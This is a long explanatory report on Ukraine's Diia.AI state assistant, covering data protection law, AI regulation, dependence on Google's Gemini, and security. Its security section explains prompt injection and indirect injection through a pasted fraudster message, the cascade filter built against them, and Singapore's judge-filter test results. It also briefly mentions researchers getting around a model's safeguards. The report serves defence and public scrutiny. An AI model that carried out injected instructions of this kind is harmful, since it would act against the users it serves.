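Yulia Derkachenko, the Ombudsman's representative for information rights, said in May 2026 that supervision was "not a natural" role for the Ombudsman's office (ZMINA, *Ukraine to establish new personal data protection agency*, 2026). She also said that privacy complaints had risen sharply in 2024 and 2025. A law to strengthen the Ombudsman's powers has still not passed (ZMINA, *Shadow report for European Commission highlights gaps in ombudsman legislation in Ukraine*, 2026).

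### The stalled reform

Two bills would change this. Bill 8153, which deputies registered in October 2022, would replace the 2010 law with one modelled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Bill 6177, from 2021, would create a National Commission for Personal Data Protection and Access to Public Information.

Bill 8153 would affect Diia.AI, judging by the summary in SUD.UA's *No one will be able to approach you with a camera* (2026). The ministry would have to report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it. State bodies would need data protection officers who carry out internal audits. A service would have to tell users what data it collects, who may receive the data and how long it stores them. The bill also provides for new fines.

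If a failed update let thousands of names through the gateway, the 72-hour rule would require the ministry to tell someone outside the government. At present, the public would depend on the ministry to disclose it voluntarily.

The bill has passed its first reading but not its second. In December 2025 the Verkhovna Rada Committee on Human Rights considered preparations for the second reading. Six months later, Derkachenko said that the text was under revision, that Council of Europe experts had assessed it favourably, and that the working group that would finalise it had not yet met. At the end of October 2026, ZMINA still described the 2010 law as being in force.

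The commission is even further behind. Under the government's roadmap for joining the EU, it should be operating by the end of 2026. Its bill has not advanced in parliament for five years, so it will almost certainly miss the deadline.

Outside pressure has had little effect so far. The European Commission's 2025 enlargement report found that Ukraine had made "no progress" in aligning its data protection law with the EU's, according to EMPR.media's *Ukraine Made No Progress on Personal Data Protection Despite EU Requirements*. The EU has made an aligned law a benchmark for membership, and officials say this requirement would apply even to an accelerated accession, according to Practice Source's *List of EU requirements for Ukraine's accession*. ZMINA has also published a list of ten bills that human rights groups want parliament to revise and adopt, with bill 8153 listed first.

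Creating the commission will be hard even with a law. Ihor Rozkladai of the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM), a Ukrainian think tank, said at the conference where Derkachenko spoke that it would need substantial funding. Tetiana Avdieieva, a senior lawyer at the Digital Security Lab, asked where Ukraine would find people who know European law and understand how data systems work. She said no party or politically influenced body should appoint the members. Their independence matters for Diia.AI because the commission would have to supervise one of the government's most prominent projects.

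### When is encoded text personal data?

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on encoded data in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The case began with the 2017 collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on its handling of the case. It gave each comment a code and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had carried out a valuation. Only the SRB could match the codes to names.

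Some of the people who had submitted comments complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands, and the dispute went to court.

The Court of Justice decided three points that bear on Diia.AI:

1. A person's opinion is information about that person, even if the text says nothing else about them.
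2. Encoded data are not automatically personal data for everyone. They remain personal for whoever can restore the names. For a recipient without the key, the answer depends on whether it could identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, including a comparison with other information.
3. The duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when the controller collects them, and it depends on what the controller knows. The SRB therefore had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte couldn't identify anyone.

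The ministry can identify who has logged in to Diia and keeps the list of placeholders, so every request is personal data when the ministry holds it, even a plain "I need an income certificate". Under the third point, the ministry would also have to tell Olena that her words go to Google, however well the gateway works. A statement that Google receives "no personal data" would not replace that notice.

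For Google the answer varies from one message to the next.

| What Google receives | Is it personal data for Google? |
|---|---|
| "I need an income certificate" | Probably not |
| "I need a residence certificate for my son Person 1, Address 1" | Probably not, unless Google can link it to other data |
| The sergeant's message, with his injury and its date | Quite possibly, because the details may point to one man |
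| A message in which the gateway missed "Danylo Kovalenko" | Yes |

Google could in principle link more messages to their authors than Deloitte could, because it holds so much other information about people, such as their searches and where their phones have been. But under the test, only the means a recipient is reasonably likely to use count. The Court has said in an earlier case that a means doesn't count if the law forbids it or it would take disproportionate effort. Google would have to search its consumer records to find who wrote a business customer's text, which would risk its cloud business for very little gain.

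The judgment also leaves open how its reasoning applies to Google, which processes requests on the ministry's behalf, whereas Deloitte was working as an independent valuer. One could argue that a processor only carries out the controller's own processing, so data that are personal for the ministry stay personal while Google's computers work on them. A cautious controller would avoid the argument by signing a full processor contract and treating every request as personal data. This would also be simpler in practice, because nobody can sort messages into this table's rows before sending them.

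The text can also become personal data if Google passes it on. If Google had to give stored requests to an American agency that could identify who wrote them, the requests would be personal data for that transfer and for anything the agency then did with them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this test to the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, even if someone else can. The Commission could also set criteria for deciding when encoded data stop being personal for a recipient. European data protection authorities objected in February 2026 that the new definition would narrow protection too far. The change would help Google more than the ministry, because the ministry would still hold the list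 of placeholders. Until the EU's legislators adopt such a change, the judgment remains the best guide.

EU law may already apply to some of Diia.AI's users. The ministry's guide for developers notes that the GDPR protects people in the EU even when an organisation elsewhere processes their data. Millions of Ukrainians have taken refuge in the EU, and many of them still need Ukrainian documents. It is less certain that a European authority could enforce the GDPR against a ministry outside the EU. Enforcing it against Google would be easier, because a processor established in the EU has its own duties under the GDPR, wherever its customer is.

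### Rules for AI

Ukraine has no AI law yet. The ministry's 2025 guide is voluntary but a useful standard, because the ministry wrote it with lawyers, academics and technology companies for projects much like its own. It defines depersonalised data as data from which a developer has removed or changed everything that identifies a person "directly or indirectly". By that definition, replacing the sergeant's village with "Address 1" is not enough if his injury still identifies him.

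The guide also tells developers to map in detail where personal data go, name the people responsible at each stage, decide when to delete the data, and assess the effect on privacy before they start. It calls for constant audits of the risks to users once a model is working in a chatbot. If the ministry followed its own advice, it already has most of the documents an outsider would need to check its claim.

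The Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026) sets deadlines for more rules. The version on the ministry's website has blanks for the order's date and number, so it may be a draft.

| Deadline | Measure |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The ministry submits an AI bill to the Cabinet |
| December 2026 | Classification of datasets and a compulsory security assessment before state AI projects |
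| December 2027 | At least 20 services on the portal use AI |
| December 2027 | A public "transparency panel" with information on the algorithms in public services |
| December 2027 | A voluntary human rights assessment, based on a Council of Europe method |
| December 2027 | A cybersecurity standard for AI systems |
| June 2028 | A bill for a single digital regulator that would also oversee the AI market |

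The plan calls for AI in 20 services by the month the transparency panel opens, half a year before the government is due to have a bill for the regulator. By then, Diia.AI will have been open to the public for more than two years.

A 2026 draft law, "On Artificial Intelligence", would be stricter than the plan's voluntary assessment, though it is unclear whether the ministry intends to submit this text. Public bodies would have to assess the effect of any high-risk system on human rights before using it, then publish a summary. If they couldn't reduce an unacceptable risk, they would have to abandon the system. Google would have to give the ministry the technical information it needs to comply. The draft exempts systems used purely for defence or national security, but not their use in public services, so Diia.AI would not qualify for the exemption, even in wartime.

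Whether Diia.AI would count as high-risk depends on the draft's annex of critical areas. The EU's AI Act, which the draft broadly follows, counts a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge who is entitled to essential benefits or services. Today's assistant probably falls outside that category, because it picks a service from a list and Diia's ordinary software checks the user's rights. The planned proactive service could come closer to the category if AI helped to decide which benefits a person qualifies for. The omnibus package also included a proposal to postpone the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

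The AI Act's main duty for an ordinary public chatbot is to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and the Ukrainian draft has the same rule. Diia.AI easily meets it because its name includes "AI". But the rule doesn't cover where messages are sent, so data protection law remains the main test of the ministry's claim.

### Who has checked?

The ministry does not appear to have published an impact assessment or an independent audit of Diia.AI, and the Ombudsman does not appear to have issued an opinion on it. Unpublished assessments or audits may exist, since Ukrainian law does not generally require the ministry to publish them. According to Apolitical, the ministry's AI unit has acknowledged that it still has governance work to do before the assistant fully complies with European rules.

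A security certificate would be weaker evidence than it seems. Ukrainian law long required state systems to have a certified set of protections (KSZI), and a 2025 reform began to replace this with a new form of security authorisation. Either would show that someone had checked a particular system against official requirements. But a certificate for Diia as a whole might not cover an assistant that the ministry added later, and it would give little indication of how often the gateway misses a name.

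The ministry also paid outside hackers to look for flaws in the Diia app through bug bounties in 2020 and 2021, years before the assistant. A new bug bounty could test the gateway with invented names, but only if the ministry showed participants what Diia sends to Google, because they can't tell from the chat alone whether Gemini received "Danylo" or "Person 1".

Ukrainian lawyers and rights groups have concentrated on the law and the missing regulator. EMPR.media reported that Kostiantyn Korsun, a cybersecurity specialist, took the European Commission's finding to mean roughly that nobody in Ukraine had seriously worked on data protection. He was criticizing the whole system and didn't test the ministry's claim about Gemini.

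Some of the people best qualified to examine Diia.AI also advise the ministry. Avdieieva sits on its expert committee on AI and helped write the guide for developers, and CEDEM was a partner in that work. This doesn't make their views less honest, and it may give them access that others lack. But a review by people with no role at the ministry would carry more weight with the public.

### Documents that would settle the question

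Most of the evidence would fit in a few documents.

| Document | What it would show | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the data flows | Which systems receive a message and what each one keeps | Only in outline, from Kitsoft |
| Impact assessment | Which risks the ministry considered, including indirect clues | Apparently not |
| Contract and settings for Vertex AI | Google's role, where it processes requests and what it stores | Google's standard terms are, but the ministry's contract is not |
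| Test of the gateway | How many names it misses in realistic Ukrainian messages | Apparently not |
| Privacy notice or consent text | Whether users learn about Google and how long Diia keeps chats | Unclear |
| Notice to the Ombudsman | Whether the ministry has declared high-risk processing | Unclear |
| Security certificate or authorisation | Whether officials examined the assistant itself | Apparently not |
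| Independent audit | Whether the system works as the ministry describes | Apparently not |

The gateway test and the Vertex AI settings would help most, because together they would show what reaches Google and how long Google keeps it. The other documents mainly show whether the ministry has met its legal duty.

Journalists and campaigners could ask for all of them under Ukraine's law on access to public information. The ministry normally has five working days to reply, or up to 20 for a large request. It can withhold details that would help an attacker, but it has to justify the refusal and release the rest. As a user, Olena can also ask the ministry what data it holds about her and who has received it, and the data protection law gives the ministry 30 days to answer.

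## How is the agent protected against manipulation and cyberattack?

Diia.AI checks messages with a filter that the state's own engineers built after finding ready-made ones too unreliable. No such filter stops every attempt to manipulate a language model, so the limits on what Gemini can do matter more. Gemini has no direct access to state registers and can request only a short list of services from Diia. The three best-known cyberattacks on Ukraine's digital services since 2022 hit websites, a phone network and databases, and the choice of language model would not have affected any of them.

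### What prompt injection is

Prompt injection is text written to make a language model ignore its instructions. It works because the model receives the developers' instructions, the user's message and any official passages as one continuous text. Developers can label the parts, but nothing forces the model to obey one part and treat another only as information. If a user types a command into the surname field of a well-built online form, the form stores it as a surname, whereas a language model given the same command might carry it out.

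Someone other than the user can also attack the agent. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads. Diia.AI gives attackers few opportunities to do this as long as Gemini sees only official texts chosen by the ministry and no register data. But a fraudster could send Olena a ready-made message and persuade her to paste it into the chat, much as people are already persuaded to read out codes from their bank.

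A successful attack on an assistant that only answers questions produces a bad answer. That can still do damage in wartime, because Russian propaganda could use a screenshot of the state's assistant giving a false rule about mobilisation, whoever provoked the answer. An agent can also carry out an attacker's instructions. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) lists unauthorised actions and leaked data among the results of such attacks.

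Diia.AI's current functions are fairly harmless. If someone tricked it into ordering Olena's residence certificate, she would receive a document she didn't need. The ministry plans to add more functions. According to dev.ua, Borniakov said in May 2026 that users would be able to ask by voice to sell a car, change a driving licence or register an address. An unwanted change of address would be much harder to undo.

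### Who has been attacking the assistant?

Borniakov described "a very large part" of the portal's 6 million requests as attacks. He gave no number, and the phrase "the lion's share" is dev.ua's, not his. He called the attacks phishing, which normally means tricking people into handing over their data, but he described a constant effort "to break the bot's logic", which is closer to prompt injection.

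Many of these people were probably just curious about what they could make a new government chatbot do. Borniakov said the team had to add another layer of protection, and that the attempts had since decreased somewhat. He did not say whether any had succeeded. He spoke a day after the app launch, before millions of new users had tried the assistant.

### How the filter works

The extra layer is probably the filter that Volodymyr Holomb presented in *Defence-in-Depth* at a Fwdays conference in Kyiv three weeks earlier. Holomb is an engineer at the AI centre of the state enterprise Diia. The filter is a cascade, in which checks that use few resources run first and a more resource-intensive one runs only if necessary.

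Fast classifiers, small programs that sort messages into harmless ones and attacks, handle most of the traffic. They should pass "I need an income certificate" at once and block a crude attempt to override the assistant's instructions. If they can't decide, a language model examines the message in context. Holomb's summary of the talk doesn't include thresholds, error rates or the share of messages that reach the language model.

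The team's first problem was with ready-made filters, which Holomb found far less reliable in real use than in laboratory tests. Le and colleagues give a plausible reason, which is that many public test sets combine old, repetitive attacks with very simple harmless messages, so a filter can score well just by reacting to suspicious words. Such a filter may miss a new kind of attack and block an honest user who writes "ignore my last message".

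The team also rejected having a large language model judge every message, because of the cost. Diia would need two model calls for each question, one to check it and one to answer it. Users would also wait longer. If classifiers took 0.04 seconds and settled a hypothetical 90% of messages, and a judge took 1.5 seconds on each of the rest, the average delay would be about 0.2 seconds instead of 1.5.

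A cascade's weak point is its first stage. If the classifiers pass 5% of attacks as harmless, the cascade misses at least 5%, however good the judge is. Holomb acknowledges that the design involves compromises.

The summary doesn't specify which language model acts as judge, where it runs, or whether it reads messages before or after the gateway cleans them.

### The Ukrainian safety dataset

In 2026 the ministry published about 31,200 Ukrainian-language examples for training or testing safety filters. It adapted them from a dataset by the American chipmaker NVIDIA and posted them under its verified account, MINTSYFRAGOVUA, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data.

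NVIDIA used the original to train *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, an open-weight safety model. The model labels users' messages and chatbots' replies as safe or unsafe, and assigns unsafe ones to one or more of 23 categories. It supports nine languages, not including Ukrainian.

Translation alone would not be enough for Ukraine. A filter trained elsewhere may flag a message about an explosion in the yard as a threat, when the sender may be someone in Kharkiv starting an application for housing aid. A filter can be trained to distinguish the two using Ukrainian examples. A model with 8 billion parameters can also run on the state's own machines.

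The ministry's page doesn't mention Diia.AI, so it is unclear whether the assistant uses the dataset. The dataset would also solve only part of the problem, because a safety model mainly screens for harmful content such as violence, which a polite request for a neighbour's certificate doesn't contain.

### What Singapore's filter achieved

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, runs a central filter for public service chatbots and has published test results for it. The filter uses Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a smaller relative of the model on which Diia.AI launched, as a judge. Holomb's team considered this kind of judge too expensive to use on every message.

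The judge follows a fixed procedure. It sets aside any fictional or academic framing, identifies what the user is really asking for, and assesses the possible harm. It then reaches a first verdict, criticises it, and gives a final verdict with a confidence level. It reads the whole conversation because an attacker can spread a manipulation over several innocent-looking messages.

Le and colleagues tested the judge on 770 harmless messages from Singapore's public service chatbots and 159 attacks that another language model had generated. They ran the same procedure with other models and compared the results with those of ready-made filters. The counts in the table follow from the precision and recall they report.

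| Filter | Attacks caught, of 159 | Harmless messages blocked, of 770 | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as judge | 138 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview as judge | 146 | 37 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 125 | 3 | 4.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, a specialised safety model | 117 | 15 | 0.5 |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 63 | 133 | 0.04 |
| Meta's Prompt Guard classifier | 25 | 37 | 0.04 |

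The two small classifiers ran almost instantly but missed most of the attacks, which supports Holomb's complaint about ready-made filters. The figures for a seventh product, Amazon's, imply that it blocked 767 of the 770 harmless messages, which looks more like a fault in the test than a fair measure of the product. Combining several judges brought only small gains, and every group of four did worse than the best group of three drawn from it.

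Even a good filter would make many mistakes at Diia's scale. Suppose the portal receives 300,000 requests a month and 1% are attacks. With the error rates of the judge Singapore chose, the filter would miss about 400 of the 3,000 attacks and block about 11,600 honest messages. The second figure is probably too high, because GovTech deliberately included in its test harmless messages that resemble attacks, but a strict filter could still block more citizens than attackers.

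The results may not carry over to Ukrainian, and 929 messages is a small sample. Le and colleagues also found that the same message can get a different verdict on another attempt, even with the model's randomness setting at zero, so an attacker whose message fails may succeed by sending it again.

### Limits that hold when the filter fails

Every filter in the Singapore test missed some attacks, so an agent needs limits that work even when an attack goes undetected. Ordinary software can enforce these limits whatever the language model outputs.

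| Limit | What it prevents | Is it documented for Diia.AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own login decides whose records Diia opens | Getting a stranger's document | Yes, by Kitsoft, but without details of the check |
| A fixed list of services | Actions that the developers never offered | Yes, in outline, but the full list is not public |
| Confirmation before an action | Orders that the user didn't intend | Not as a general rule |
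| Register access outside the model | Extracting register data through Gemini | Yes, by Fedorov and Kitsoft |

If an attacker logs in as himself and persuades Gemini to request Danylo Kovalenko's residence certificate, Diia's software should refuse, because its records don't show the attacker as Danylo's parent. The attacker also can't get Danylo's register entry from Gemini, because Gemini never had it. The fixed list of actions that Diia gives Gemini through the Model Context Protocol blocks a request to delete the entry, as long as deletion isn't on the list.

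The login doesn't help if Olena pastes in a fraudster's message, because Diia would then act with her rights. It would help if Diia asked her to confirm each action first, on a fixed screen naming the service and the person it concerns. Diia's own software should write that screen, not Gemini. Traffic fines already work somewhat like this, since the assistant supplies a payment link and the user decides whether to pay. No official has described such a step for certificates. Confirmation would be a small inconvenience for a certificate and should be compulsory for selling a car.

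Ukraine's cyber defence agency recommends similar limits. The State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection has drawn up voluntary advice on securing AI systems, *Рекомендації з кіберзахисту інформаційно-комунікаційних систем, які використовують технології штучного інтелекту*. It defines prompt injection as a way to bypass protection or obtain unauthorised information or access. Its countermeasures include:

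- a list of permitted commands, and caps on the length and complexity of requests
- restrictions on how much information, and what kind, the model receives for each request
- different access rights for different users, with a second proof of identity for critical or privileged requests
- monitoring of requests and replies, with automatic blocking of suspicious ones

Some of this advice conflicts with privacy. Monitoring means keeping records of what people wrote, which hackers could steal. The agency also gives OpenAI's moderation service as an example of a ready-made filter, but using it would send citizens' messages to another American company.

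### Three attacks on Ukraine's digital services

Attackers can disrupt Diia.AI without manipulating the chatbot, because it also needs a working portal or app, a phone or internet connection, and state registers. Between 2022 and 2024, attackers disabled each of these except the app.

| Attack | What stopped working | Recovery time | What a similar attack would hit in Diia.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government websites, January 2022 | About 70 sites, including the Diia portal | About a day for most sites, several days for some | The portal assistant |
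| Kyivstar, December 2023 | Mobile service for about 24 million subscribers, and home internet | Eight days | Access for customers with no other connection |
| Ministry of Justice registers, December 2024 | About 60 registers | About a month | Documents and lookups that need those registers |

On the night of 13 January 2022, six weeks before the full-scale invasion, hackers replaced the front pages of Ukrainian government websites with a warning to "be afraid and expect the worst". Around the same time, malware destroyed data on some government computers. A Ukrainian security official said the attackers had used a private company's administrator access to the sites. Kitsoft, which had built many of the sites and later worked on Diia.AI, confirmed that hackers had damaged its systems.

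Ukrainian officials said at the time that no personal data had leaked. In 2024 American prosecutors charged five Russian military intelligence officers over the campaign. The indictment lists the state portal for digital services among the targets and alleges that the hackers stole sensitive data, including patients' health records, from some of the systems they attacked.

A similar attack today could take the portal assistant offline, though the app's assistant might keep working because it has a separate architecture. An intruder with a contractor's access could also do less visible and more harmful things, such as stopping the gateway from removing names, and neither the filter nor Gemini would prevent this.

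The attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, began on 12 December 2023. It also disrupted card payments and air-raid alerts in some places. The Security Service of Ukraine later said that the hackers had been inside the network since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers. If this happened again, millions of people would be unable to reach Diia.AI even if it was working normally. Others might be unable to log in because they would not receive their bank's code by text message.

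On 19 December 2024 a cyberattack forced the Ministry of Justice to suspend its registers, which record births, marriages, companies and property. Notaries couldn't complete property sales, and some services in Diia stopped too. The ministry first expected the recovery to take about two weeks, but it restored the registers in stages until late January.

If this attack were repeated, Diia.AI could still explain how to get a document, but it might not be able to issue Danylo's residence certificate if Diia checks the birth register to confirm who his parents are. Income certificates might still be available, because they rely on tax data, which the Ministry of Justice doesn't keep.

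All three attacks happened before Diia.AI existed, so replacing Gemini would not protect the assistant against similar ones. Where the state keeps its data is more relevant. In February 2026 the ministry said Google's cloud automatically verifies every entry point and device, which could make a contractor's stolen password less useful. But a cloud copy protects data better from a missile than from an intruder with permission to delete it. After the 2024 attack, the pro-Russian group XakNet claimed to have wiped backups in Poland, but the Ministry of Justice restored the registers, so some copy evidently survived.

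### Attackers with AI, and fake copies of Diia

Attackers now use language models too. In October 2026, deputy minister Vitalii Balashov said the security centre of the state enterprise Diia could identify AI use in some attacks with almost 100% certainty (Korrespondent.net, *ИИ уже помогает хакерам атаковать Украину*, 2026). The centre uses commercial defence products, and its staff use AI to help search event logs and raise alerts. Balashov added that an experienced specialist can still notice things AI misses.

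A month earlier Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a Russian espionage campaign that used its Claude model to automate attacks on Ukrainian military, diplomatic and government bodies, according to ZN.UA's *Anthropic зірвала масштабну російську кібершпигунську кампанію проти України*. Language models also make prompt injection easier, because they can produce thousands of variations on a message until one gets past the filter. GovTech generated its test attacks similarly, by having a model revise each attempt.

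No successful attack on Diia.AI appears to have become public. Fake copies of Diia are a more familiar threat. Економічна правда reported that in June 2026 Diia's team blocked a website with a similar address that asked people to download a fake Diia app through their browser in order to get their personal data. The report did not mention a fake version of the assistant.

A fake assistant would be an effective way to steal data, because it could ask for a tax number or a bank code in the middle of an otherwise normal conversation. The gateway and the filter can't protect anyone typing into a fake chat. Diia's team reminded people that the real app is available only from the App Store and Google Play. According to the launch advice, users need not give the assistant any passport or banking data, so a chat that insists on such data is probably not Diia.AI.

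## What would stop if Google or Washington cut off access?

If the ministry lost access to Gemini, the Diia.AI chat would stop working. Digital documents, state registers and Diia's ordinary menus would keep working because none of them depends on a language model. For now, most users would find the loss a nuisance, but it would be far more serious if the chat became the main way to access public services.

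Kyslyi, the ministry's chief AI officer, told Marchandon and Lo Nostro in July 2026 that Gemini was an "interim" solution and that Ukraine would favour models it can run on its own servers. He said a model's country of origin does not matter as long as the supplier lets Ukraine run it. Google does not offer the ministry a copy of Gemini to run, so Diia.AI, the state's best-known AI product, is an exception to this policy.

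Kyslyi said that a recent US order to the AI company Anthropic showed that AI sovereignty was "a necessity". He already held this view two days before the order, when 24 Канал published an interview in which he said open models were already good enough for most tasks.

### An order from Washington

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that foreign governments also lost access.

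The order arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same ones. Washington let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter filter that also blocks harmless programming requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud were promised renewed access as quickly as possible but were given no date.

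The order did not affect Diia.AI, and a similar one against Google would probably not affect it either. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so a government assistant running on one of them would have kept working. Diia.AI uses Gemini Flash, which is not Google's strongest model. An order about hacking would be more likely to cover the versions Google has adapted for cybersecurity, which are already limited to approved customers, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

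Still, the case shows how little warning a foreign government might get. Using servers in the European Union would not help, because the order depended on who the user was, not where the servers were. Washington may not need an order to restrict access. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that such decisions could lead foreign governments to avoid depending on American AI.

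### A political decision

Ukraine had already lost American support suddenly for political reasons. In early March 2025, days after President Donald Trump and Zelenskyy argued in front of cameras at the White House, the United States paused military aid and stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. It also suspended Ukrainian accounts in a programme that gives allies satellite images from the American company Maxar. On 11 March, after talks with Ukrainian officials in Saudi Arabia, Washington agreed to resume its support.

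The satellite images are the closest parallel to Gemini because a private company, Maxar, produces them. But the US government had bought the images and was sharing them with Ukraine. It stopped sharing them but did not forbid Maxar to sell to Ukraine. Google itself gives Diia.AI free access to Gemini, so the US government would have to use a legal power such as export controls or sanctions to stop it.

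Washington also has little reason to single out Diia.AI. Cutting off a chatbot that issues residence certificates would give the United States almost no leverage in negotiations, whereas cutting off intelligence did because it put Ukrainian soldiers in danger within days. Diia.AI is more likely to lose access to Gemini through a broad measure aimed at something else, such as a ban on supplying certain AI models to foreign governments.

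Google could also suspend the ministry's account, for example if it thought someone was using the account for attacks. But Google has good reason to avoid a long suspension, because it promotes Diia.AI as a success story for Gemini.

### A technical failure

On 12 June 2025, less than three months before Diia.AI opened, much of Google Cloud failed, including Vertex AI. A faulty change reached the program that checks whether each customer's request is authorised and within its limits. Google copies such changes around the world within seconds, so the program crashed in many regions. Engineers found the cause in about ten minutes, and most regions recovered within a few hours, though some services took longer.

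An assistant that relied only on Vertex AI would have been unavailable or unreliable for part of that day. European servers would not have prevented this, because the fault also spread to Google's European regions.

Diia.AI could also slow down or reject requests when Google's systems are working normally, if too many people write at once. A large missile attack could cause such a surge, as residents ask about compensation and temporary housing. Google sells reserved capacity and a faster priority service, and sets limits for standard customers based on how much they spend. It is unclear what limits apply to a ministry that pays nothing. In May 2026 the ministry was calculating the server capacity it would need at peak times and negotiating with Google for more resources and special support terms, according to Компьютерное Обозрение.

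### The end of a model version

Google regularly retires old versions of Gemini and has already retired the one Diia.AI launched on, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The stable version of that model came out on 5 February 2025. Google Cloud originally planned to retire it a year later, then postponed the date to 1 June 2026. Requests to a retired model typically return an error, according to Google Cloud.

The ministry must therefore have moved the portal assistant to another version, unless it has a special arrangement with Google. The app's assistant may never have used 2.0 Flash, because Google blocks new access to a model one month before retiring it, and the app's assistant launched within that month, on 14 May.

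No official appears to have named the replacement. If the ministry chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, it may soon have to move again, because in May Google promised to keep that version only until 16 October 2026. One customer reported on Google's developer forum, in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, that Google would offer "Extended Lifecycle Access" from October, so 2.5 Flash may remain available after that date. Google offers the newer models in the EU, so Diia should not face the problem the same customer reported in Canada, where they did not seem to be available on local servers.

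Before switching to a new version of Gemini, the team has to test it in Ukrainian, because it might alter a placeholder such as "Person 1", choose the wrong certificate or be open to manipulation that did not work on the old one. Google publishes retirement dates in advance, so a well-run team can avoid an interruption, but it has to repeat this work every year or so, on Google's timetable. A model on the state's own servers would change only when the ministry chose to change it.

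### The end of free use

Kyslyi said Google provides the tokens for Diia.AI free, so using Gemini costs the state budget nothing. Компьютерное Обозрение described the arrangement as a grant of cloud resources that supported the project at its start. Grants usually have a limit or an end date, but neither side has published one.

A rough estimate suggests that Ukraine could afford to pay. It depends on three figures:

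- **Price:** Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.15 per million tokens of input and $0.60 per million tokens of output, according to LLM Reference's *Using Gemini 2.0 Flash on GCP Vertex AI*. Google launched 2.5 Flash at $0.30 and $2.50.
- **Length:** Suppose each message uses 8,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. Most of the input would be the standing instructions, the list of services, official texts and earlier messages.
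- **Traffic:** The app had 3 million users in its first month, according to EconoTimes. Early portal users sent about three messages each in two weeks. At that rate, the app would receive roughly 10 million messages a month.

Under these assumptions, a message costs $0.0015 with 2.0 Flash and $0.00365 with 2.5 Flash. The table's last column shows the bill for a hypothetical model that costs ten times as much as 2.0 Flash.

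| Messages a month | Yearly bill, 2.0 Flash prices | Yearly bill, 2.5 Flash prices | Yearly bill, ten times 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million, if the novelty wears off | $18,000 | $44,000 | $180,000 |
| 10 million, about the app's first month | $180,000 | $440,000 | $1.8 million |
| 100 million, about four from every Diia user | $1.8 million | $4.4 million | $18 million |

The middle row at 2.5 Flash prices is the most useful guide, and it comes to about two cents a year for each Diia user. The true figure could be several times higher or lower. Newer models can generate hidden reasoning before they answer, which Google charges for as output. If that raised output to 2,000 tokens a message, the $440,000 would roughly double. Caching would lower the bill because Google charges less for text it has recently processed, but the ministry would lose that discount if it turned caching off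 to protect privacy. The estimate excludes voice, the safety filter and the staff who run the system.

The state's AI Factory, a computing project meant to support Diia.AI and other services, costs 227.5 million hryvnias, according to dev.ua's *State AI Factory*. That is about $5 million, or more than ten years of spending at the middle estimate. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to replace Gemini at today's level of use, and control is a better one.

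A sudden end to free use could still interrupt the service. The ministry would need a budget and a contract, which Ukrainian public bodies can't always arrange quickly. It would also have little bargaining power on price until it had another model ready. In *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, a Google customer who had chosen 2.0 Flash for its low price asked whether their company now had to move to a model that cost many times more. The free supply would need to last at least until Siaivo is ready. InternetUA reported in August that the model would open to users in January 2027.

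### What would stop, and what would go on?

The effect depends on how much Ukraine loses. The table starts with the smallest loss.

| What Ukraine loses | What stops | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| One version of Gemini | The chat, until the team switches to another version | Everything else |
| All versions of Gemini | The chat and its voice mode, until the ministry connects another model | Documents, registers, menus and the separate support consultant |
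| All of Google Cloud | The chat, and any other state systems that run there | Systems on Ukrainian servers or in other clouds |
| All American technology services | The chat, the support consultant built on ChatGPT, American cloud storage and, in time, normal app updates | Registers on Ukrainian servers, and probably the installed Diia app for a while |

Losing all of Google Cloud could be much worse than losing Gemini, because the ministry also keeps some government data there and has not said whether another copy exists. The scenario in the last row is very unlikely, and if it happened, the chatbot would be a minor concern. Google and Apple also supply the software on almost all Ukrainian phones, so a Ukrainian language model would not make Diia independent of American companies.

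If Gemini alone failed, Olena Kovalenko could still open her digital passport, because Diia fetches documents from the registers without Gemini. She could also look for her son's residence certificate in the menus instead of asking for it in the chat.

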